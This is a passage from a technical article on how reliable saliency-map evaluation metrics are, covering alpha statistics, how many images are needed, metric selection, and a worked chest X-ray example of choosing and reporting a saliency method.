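For rankings, the reliability of a single image is Krippendorff's alpha, because alpha is effectively the average correlation between two images' rankings. Solving the formula for the number of images needed to reach a reliability of 0.9 gives

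$$n = \frac{9(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

The results for the 2019 metrics, without edge detection and with AOPC after 100 steps, are:

| Metric | Replacement colour | Alpha | Reliability of an average over 10 images | Images needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC-MoRF | Mean | 0.37 | 0.85 | 16 |
| AOPC-LeRF | Random | 0.28 | 0.80 | 24 |
| AOPC-LeRF | Mean | 0.23 | 0.75 | 31 |
| AOPC-MoRF | Random | 0.13 | 0.60 | 61 |
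| F | Random | 0.09 | 0.50 | 91 |
| F | Mean | 0.04 | 0.29 | 216 |

A reliability of 0.9 means that the methods' average ranks from two separate samples of that size would have a correlation of about 0.9. The figure of 216 images is the least certain, because the confidence interval for that alpha is 0.03 to 0.05, which corresponds to 171 to 291 images. These numbers apply to the whole ranking, so they differ from Gomez and Mouchère's estimates of how many images it takes to find the single best method.

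Tomsett and colleagues conclude that comparative rankings of saliency methods "can be untrustworthy". Their evidence supports this for a single new image, but not for an average over many similar images. Averaged over the study's 10,000 test images, even F, with an alpha of 0.04, has a reliability of 0.998. The large number of images also made their confidence intervals for the average AOPC scores very narrow.

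Educational tests have long relied on this kind of averaging. Verhelst reports the variances for 15 reading questions from PISA, an international survey of school students. In England, differences between students made up about 15% of the total variance, while the student-by-question variance made up 60%. One question would therefore have a reliability of about 0.19, within the range of the saliency metrics, while all 15 together would reach 0.78. PISA's students answered each question once, so some of the 60% may be chance rather than real differences in which questions each student found hard.

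#### What a reliable average leaves out

An average ranking can be highly reliable and still be wrong for many images. If a metric scores saliency method A above method B on 60% of images, alpha is only 0.04, but an average over thousands of images will almost certainly rank A first. A developer who uses A for every image will then have the worse map, by the metric's scores, on 40% of them.

A ranking can be reliable overall without reliably separating every pair of methods. Even with 10,000 images, Tomsett and colleagues could not separate the average AOPC-MoRF scores of sensitivity and deep Taylor decomposition when they replaced pixels with the mean colour. Adding images reduces the uncertainty around each average, but it does not separate two methods that score equally well.

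The Spearman-Brown formula also assumes that the images are drawn independently from the population of interest. Shavelson and Webb discuss a weaker condition, exchangeability, which requires only that swapping the observed images for unobserved ones would not change the statistical pattern. A test set of assorted photos may meet this condition for similar photos, but a set of frog photos does not meet it for photos in general. Suppose half of the method-by-image variance in the example comes from the image's class, so that some methods do better on frogs and others on trucks. A ranking of methods for all classes, based on their average scores on 27 frog photos, would then have a reliability of 1/(1 + 1 + 2/27), or 0.48, instead of 0.9, and adding more frog photos could raise it only to 0.5.

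The same limit applies to every choice that a study holds constant. For example, the best method on AOPC-MoRF changed with the replacement colour, and adding more images cannot resolve this disagreement. If the method-by-colour variance were half the method variance, the average scores from a study with one colour could rank methods for all colours with a reliability of at most 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

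*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* found that rankings can also change with the network and dataset. The 2019 warning about comparative rankings therefore still applies to averages when a developer uses them for a different network, dataset or version of the metric.

### Cronbach's alpha and a stricter test of metrics

In their study of concepts inside language models, Li and colleagues required a score of at least 0.9 for both test-retest reliability and Cronbach's alpha, which they used to measure consistency across subsets of the data.

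Cronbach's alpha compares the variance of a total score with the variances of its parts. If $X_j$ is the set of concept scores from subset $j$, and $X_{\text{all}}$ is their sum over $J$ subsets, then

$$\alpha_C = \frac{J}{J-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_j \sigma^2_{X_j}}{\sigma^2_{X_{\text{all}}}}\right)$$

Cronbach's alpha is 0 when the parts are uncorrelated, because the variance of the total then equals the sum of their variances. Alpha is higher when the parts rise and fall together, because the total varies more. For two parts that each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.5, the total has a variance of 3, so alpha is 2 × (1 − 2/3), or 0.67.

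Li and colleagues rejected four measures:

- LLM-Score failed the retest. It asks a language model to describe a concept and then to predict from the description where the concept will be active.
- GRAD-Loss failed on consistency across subsets. It strengthens a concept very slightly inside the model and records the change in training loss.
- IN-UCI and IN-UMass also failed on consistency across subsets. Both rate how readable a concept is by how often its typical words occur together.

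GRAD-Loss is the only faithfulness measure the study rejected. The other three it rejected measure how easily people can understand a concept.

Li and colleagues did not necessarily find better metrics than those in the 2019 study, because Cronbach's alpha describes a total over all the subsets, while Krippendorff's alpha describes agreement between single images. For complete rankings, Cronbach's alpha over $n$ images is the Spearman-Brown result for $n$ images, so every metric in the 2019 study would pass the 0.9 cut-off with 10,000 images. Li and colleagues tested each measure on ten batches of 256 text passages. If those batches were the subsets, a measure could reach 0.9 with an average correlation of only 0.47 between single batches.

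The rejection of LLM-Score also shows a drawback of using a fixed cut-off. LLM-Score had a correlation of 0.70 with human ratings of how readable a concept's inputs were, slightly higher than the 0.68 for the measure that Li and colleagues recommend for this purpose. An unreliable measure can still be useful, and averaging several runs might have improved this one, although Li and colleagues put its cost at about a dollar per concept.

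Lee and Harris warn that Cronbach's alpha is a lower bound on reliability, as Li and colleagues describe it, only if the data include every source of error that matters. Scoring subsets of one dataset on one model doesn't measure the errors that would appear with another model or perturbation method, so alpha may be too high for a researcher who wants to generalise that far. Cronbach wrote in 2004 that he no longer considered alpha the best way to examine most data, and he had developed generalizability theory partly to deal with such cases.

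### A study that nobody seems to have done

No published study appears to have applied generalizability theory to saliency metrics, though researchers have used it for other AI evaluations. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats the language model and the prompt style as separate sources of variance to check whether its results depend on the prompts. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tests whether differences in safety between language models persist across four benchmarks and four scaffolds, the software and instructions built around a model.

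*Safety Under Scaffolding* also shows how uncertain such estimates can be. Its reliability coefficient was 0.251, but with only five models, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.000 (useless) to 0.879 (very good). About 59% of the variance came from models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks, as saliency methods may do on particular images.

A study of saliency metrics could easily include thousands of images, but the number of methods would still limit how precisely it could estimate the variance between methods. With four methods drawn from a larger population, the 95% confidence interval for that variance runs from about a third of the estimate to 14 times it, however many images the researcher scores. Shavelson and Webb reviewed simulations in which a stable estimate of the variance from each source of error required at least eight examples of that source. The 2019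 study had only four real methods, while Gevaert and colleagues compared 14. A researcher who cares only about four particular methods can treat them as fixed and avoid this uncertainty, but the result will then apply only to those four.

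## Choosing and reporting a metric

Each kind of reliability suits a different decision, so a developer should decide what the scores are for before choosing a statistic.

| Decision | What to compute | Result that should change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one saliency method for a dataset | The average lead of the top method over the next, with a confidence interval over images | The interval includes zero, or the winner depends on the replacement value |
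| Trust a ranking of maps on one image | Repeated scorings of that image | The winner changes between runs |
| Find images that are hard to explain | The correlation between methods over images, after subtracting the score for random removal | The correlation is near zero |
| Replace one metric with another | How often the two metrics lead to the same decision | They disagree more often than the user can accept |

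Researchers who use human raters face the same choice. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports one coefficient for the reliability of a single rater and another for the average of all raters. In *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026), people set a slider to their own threshold for a judgement, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.06. This low agreement was not a problem because the study's argument depended only on a stable average. A developer choosing one default saliency method also needs a stable average, but that is not enough for a doctor looking at the map of a single scan.

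### One developer, one classifier

Suppose a hospital developer has a finished chest X-ray classifier, 400 test images and four candidate saliency methods. The developer suspects that some of the classifier's diagnoses depend on the text markers printed in the corners of the scans. The numbers in this example are invented.

To test a suspicion about what the predictions depend on, the metric should remove the top-ranked areas and measure the drop in output, as AOPC-MoRF does. A metric that keeps only the top-ranked areas would instead test whether those areas are enough for the diagnosis.

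Next, the developer scores two meaningless maps, one random and one from an edge detector. If a real method does not beat both on average, the problem may be the method or the metric. To help find out which, the developer replaces the network's weights with random numbers. If the method's maps hardly change, the developer should drop the method. If they change a lot, the metric is more likely to be the problem, and the developer should try another replacement value or another metric.

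To pick a default method, the developer compares average scores. Grad-CAM leads Deep SHAP by 0.03, and the standard deviation of the lead across images is 0.20. With 400 images the standard error is 0.01, so the 95% confidence interval is 0.01 to 0.05 and Grad-CAM's lead is stable. With only 50 images the interval would be −0.03 to 0.09, and the developer could not tell which method scores higher on average. If the leads are normally distributed, though, Grad-CAM scores higher on only about 56% of images. The developer then repeats the comparison with a blur in place of the mean colour. If Deep SHAP now leads, more images will not resolve the disagreement, and the developer must decide which replacement better represents a missing marker.

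The average is a poor guide to any one scan. On one X-ray, Grad-CAM leads Deep SHAP by 0.08 when random values replace the removed pixels, but the lead has a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs. If the true lead is 0.08, a single run would favour Deep SHAP about 21% of the time. Averaging 25 runs cuts the standard error to 0.02, which is enough to confirm a lead of 0.08. If the average lead turned out to be 0.01, the developer should treat the two maps as tied. When the mean colour replaces the removed pixels, every run gives the same score, so the developer should instead check whether the same map leads with a different replacement.

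Gevaert and colleagues tested the repeatability of Sensitivity-n, which removes random groups of pixels. They scored the same 256 images 100 times and divided the variance between repeats by the total variance to get the share due to noise. On large photos, this share was much larger for the original metric than for their version that removes whole regions. A share of 0.2 would correspond to a test-retest reliability of 0.8. Like other test-retest figures that pool images, this reliability can overstate how consistently the metric compares two maps of the same image.

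To find hard scans, the developer subtracts each image's score for random removal from its score for each method, then correlates the results for each pair of methods. The developer should attach a warning to scans that score low with every method only if the correlations stay high. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* adds that a low score can come from a poor explanation of a good model or a good explanation of a poor one. The developer should therefore also check whether the classifier does badly on the flagged scans.

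Finally, the developer considers a faster metric that removes regions instead of pixels. Both metrics rank Grad-CAM first on average, but they agree on which of the two methods is better for only 60% of individual scans. If each metric scores Grad-CAM higher on 56% of scans, they would agree on 51% even if they were unrelated. The faster metric can replace the slower one for choosing a default method but not for choosing between two maps of the same scan. If either metric has a random component, the developer should first rerun it to rule out noise as the cause of the disagreement.

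### Published advice

The main studies agree that a developer cannot simply adopt a ranking from someone else's benchmark. Tomsett and colleagues advise users to repeat the reliability checks on their own model and data. Gevaert and colleagues recommend a new benchmark for each use case, and Fresz and colleagues recommend judging the dataset, model and saliency method together. On ImageNet, Fresz and colleagues favoured layer-wise relevance propagation and SHAP overall, but their recommendations differed by network, and they found the first method best for VGG11.

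A metric that works on ordinary photos may fail on aerial ones, because the same land cover often continues outside the hidden patch. A photo of a dog, by contrast, may have only one head to hide. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) blacked out a patch of farmland in one aerial image, and the network's probability for "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99.

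Gevaert and colleagues give the most detailed procedure, with a worked example on ImageNet. They ran a pilot study of 64 images, discarded every metric with an alpha below 0.3, and kept one from each group of closely correlated metrics. They then checked which saliency methods beat random maps using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired scores without assuming a normal distribution. Applying the 0.3 cut-off to the 2019 results without edge detection would leave only AOPC-MoRF with the mean colour and at least 60 steps.

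Grad-CAM and Deep SHAP were the strongest candidates after accounting for computation. Grad-CAM scored better than Deep SHAP on most metrics but clearly worse on two. One of these, Minimal Subset Deletion, measures how many top-ranked pixels must be removed before the prediction changes. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that a developer might choose Grad-CAM because it needs much less computation. The X-ray developer could reasonably choose Deep SHAP instead, even though it scored better on fewer metrics, because Minimal Subset Deletion is close to what that developer wants to know.

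Researchers disagree about how many replacement values to test. Tomsett and colleagues want metric developers to analyse every plausible variant. Gevaert and colleagues would test variants in the pilot study at most and then use one, since the variants' scores correlate well across images. But variants whose scores correlate across images can still rank methods differently, as happened in the experiments by Stassin and colleagues. A developer choosing a method should therefore try at least one other replacement value in the final comparison, when only a few methods remain and the test adds little extra work.

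Tomsett and colleagues also recommend looking for ways to game a metric. Fresz and colleagues found that a map marking a single correct pixel gets a perfect score on their own mosaic metrics but explains almost nothing.

#### Justifying the metric

Shanklin and colleagues start earlier, with what the explanation claims and what people will use it for. Their main case is the notice a US lender must send when it refuses credit, which has to state the principal reasons. They examine a procedure proposed by researchers at Wells Fargo. It divides the difference between the applicant's score and an approved applicant's score among several factors and names those with the largest shares.

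In their example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

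Whether this is a fault depends on the notice's purpose. Splitting the joint effect makes sense for dividing responsibility, but it makes it harder for applicants to find errors. Shanklin and colleagues do not conclude that factors should always be ranked by their individual effects, because correcting one factor may achieve nothing when either of two is enough to cause the penalty. No reliability statistic can settle the choice, since each way of ranking the factors would give the same result every time it was repeated.

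### Whether to prefer the most reliable metric

Gevaert and colleagues favour metrics with a high alpha because these metrics need fewer images to rank the methods. Klotz and colleagues also select metrics by reliability, testing each one with the toolkit MetaQuantus and then using the most reliable ones to choose a saliency method. MetaQuantus applies minor perturbations, which should hardly affect the scores, and disruptive changes, which should affect them. The second test is useful because a metric that always gave the same scores would pass the first.

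A metric can be reliable because it consistently measures an irrelevant trait, as probably happened when mosaic metrics ranked methods on photos of similar dogs. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* describes another likely case. Its three measures of a map's complexity agreed almost perfectly, and they gave especially high scores to maps from Grad-CAM and related methods, although those maps looked more compact and less noisy to the researchers than the others did. The measures treat every pixel separately, so they score a few scattered pixels as less complex than one solid region.

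Selecting metrics by reliability can also change which property the developer measures. Klotz and colleagues found that metrics of robustness and randomisation were more stable than metrics of faithfulness. Robustness metrics test whether a map stays similar when the input changes slightly, and an unfaithful map can pass this test. Comparing reliabilities only makes sense among metrics meant to measure the same property.

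The most reliable metric may not be the best. Suppose metric A has a reliability of 0.9, but its true scores correlate at only 0.3 with the faithfulness the developer cares about. Metric B has a reliability of 0.4, but its true scores correlate at 0.8. By the formula for the ceiling on validity, A's observed scores correlate with faithfulness at 0.3 × √0.9, or 0.28, and B's at 0.8 × √0.4, or 0.51. Averaging ten independent runs would raise B's correlation to 0.75 but A's only to 0.30.

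Nobody knows the true correlations, so a developer cannot do this calculation for real metrics, but it shows that noise is the easier fault to fix. Low reliability should rule out a metric only if the developer cannot use enough runs or images to average the noise away. High reliability should break ties between metrics that fit the purpose and have passed validity checks. Sarpong and Commey list one such check, in which a researcher trains a model on data with a planted shortcut and tests whether the saliency maps find it. A good metric should score the maps that find the shortcut higher than those that don't.

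### Meaningless maps and 15 combinations

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, used two other tests to choose between metrics. They ranked 14 saliency methods, an edge detector and a random map on 15 combinations of three datasets (ImageNet, photos of pets and chest X-rays) and five convolutional networks.

One test checked whether a metric ranked the random map last and the edge detector second to last. The other used the average Kendall's tau to measure how similar the metric's rankings stayed across the combinations.

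| Metric | Edge detector second to last, out of 15 | Random map last, out of 15 | Average tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 3 | 2 | 0.24 |
| Insertion on a black canvas | 4 | 11 | 0.35 |
| Insertion on a blurred canvas | 12 | 12 | 0.43 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 15 | 15 | 0.47 |

Deletion did badly. Averaged over all the combinations, random maps even scored slightly better on it than Grad-CAM. Nieradzik and colleagues propose the metric in the last row. It avoids blacking out pixels by changing every pixel value by 1 on the scale from 0 to 255, in whichever direction worsens the prediction most. It then undoes the changes, starting with the most relevant pixels, and a good map restores the prediction quickly.

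The two tests overlap. Sixteen maps form 120 pairs, and 29 of those involve the edge detector or the random map. A metric that always puts these two maps in the same last places orders those 29 pairs the same way every time, so its tau would be 0.24 even if it ranked the 14 real methods at random. If the published tau of 0.47 includes the two meaningless maps, tau among the real methods is about 0.30. The same calculation gives at least 0.25 for insertion on a blurred canvas, and possibly more than 0.30, because that metric sometimes misplaced the meaningless maps. The new metric may therefore be no more consistent than blurred insertion at ranking the methods a developer would use.

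The new metric may also have a built-in preference. Let $L$ be the network's loss, $g_i$ its gradient for pixel value $i$, and $\varepsilon$ the size of the change. For very small changes,

$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i = \varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|, \qquad \delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$$

Undoing the change to value $i$ therefore recovers about $\varepsilon|g_i|$, so undoing the changes in order of gradient size, largest first, restores the prediction fastest. A plain gradient map ranks the values in this order. The results fit this explanation. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was the best method on average, and plain gradients came second. On blurred insertion, plain gradients came last of the 14 methods.

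This is not necessarily a fault if the user wants to know how the network reacts to tiny changes, but it doesn't suit the X-ray developer, who wants to know what would happen without the marker. Nieradzik and colleagues call SmoothGrad the best method available, but their evidence supports that only for the kind of claim their metric tests.

The test with meaningless maps is still worth copying, but without requiring the edge detector to beat the random map, since there is no strong reason why it must. A faithfulness metric should only have to rank both below the real methods. Consistency across networks is a weaker criterion, because the best method may really differ from one network to another.

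### Whether to average several metrics

A single metric is easy to trick. Average Drop keeps the parts of an image that a map highlights and measures how much of the output is lost. As *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) notes, a map that highlights everything can get the best possible score, since it leaves the image unchanged. The paper describes a combined score, ADCC, as a guard against this. It is the harmonic mean of three quantities:

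$$\mathrm{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{CH}} + \frac{1}{1-\mathrm{CP}} + \frac{1}{1-\mathrm{AD}}\right)^{-1}$$

AD is Average Drop, CP is complexity (how much of the image the map highlights), and CH is coherency (how similar the map stays when the method explains the masked image). Each runs from 0 to 1. For the map that highlights everything, CP is 1, so the combined score falls to 0 despite the perfect Average Drop, whereas an ordinary average would let the good score offset the bad one.

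Nieradzik and colleagues object that ADCC inherits the flaws of its component metrics. A smaller map is not always better, and a meaningless map can have high coherency. If a network uses a whole landscape to recognise a scene, ADCC penalises the map that correctly shows this. The combined score guards against trivial maps, but it also rewards properties other than faithfulness.

Averaging can also hide differences that matter to a developer. Suppose method A scores 0.9 on a test of dependence and 0.1 on a test of sufficiency, while method B scores 0.5 on both. Their averages are equal, but A is much better for the X-ray developer. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* criticises the common practice of averaging a few normalised scores for this reason, and because one outlying metric can dominate the average.

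The study proposes ranking the methods separately on each metric, then reporting the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks. The standard deviation matters because how much the metrics disagree depends heavily on the method. The study tested 17 methods with 20 metrics and checked whether each method's ranks varied less than random ranks would. They did in a large majority of cases for Deep SHAP, but in only about 27% for gradient times input. A middling average rank is therefore more likely to reflect agreement among the metrics for Deep SHAP than for gradient times input.

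Averaging ranks does not remove the problem entirely, because if four of six faithfulness metrics are versions of deletion, the mean rank mostly reflects deletion. Removing near-duplicate metrics first, as Gevaert and colleagues do, would help.

Averaging makes most sense when the user regards the differences between the measurements as arbitrary. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages every metric over three replacement values: black, the mean colour and a blur. That is reasonable for someone with no reason to prefer one of them, but the separate results still matter because Picard and colleagues cite a study in which the deletion and insertion rankings of six methods varied with the replacement. When the metrics measure different things and a developer needs good results on all of them, requiring a minimum score on each is safer than averaging.

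### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use saliency maps and similar explanations. They published it in July 2026 as a suggestion to authors and reviewers, not as an agreed standard. Two items concern evaluation:

- R8 asks for the result of at least one sanity check, which randomises either the model's weights or its training data and tests whether the maps change.
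- R9 asks for at least one metric of faithfulness, such as infidelity or insertion, and at least one of stability, such as max-sensitivity.

Neither item covers the reliability of the metric. R8 tests the saliency method, and R9 concerns how stable the map is when the input changes, not how stable the score is when someone repeats the measurement. One of the checklist's examples, for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, reports an insertion score of 0.74 and a max-sensitivity of 0.18, but omits the insertion canvas, the spread across images and the score of a random map. In experiments by Nieradzik and colleagues, random maps averaged 0.53 on a blurred canvas and 0.30 on a black one, so a reader cannot tell how good 0.74 is.

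The missing details take little space. The X-ray developer could report the following:

- Purpose and metric: AOPC-MoRF, because the maps should show what the diagnosis depends on.
- Settings: 100 steps, the size of the removed patches, and results for both the mean colour and a blur.
- Comparison: all four saliency methods by name, with the scores of the random map and the edge detector.
- Result: Grad-CAM leads Deep SHAP by 0.03 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.05), with a standard deviation of 0.20 across 400 images, and wins on 56% of them.
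- Reliability: alpha with and without the two meaningless maps, and the variation between runs for any metric that involves chance.

The report should name the saliency methods compared, because alpha depends on them. It should also give the spread of scores, which Tomsett and colleagues found missing from earlier papers. With the mean, the spread and the share of images on which a method wins, a reader can judge whether the result is good enough to choose a default method, to choose a method for a single scan, or neither.
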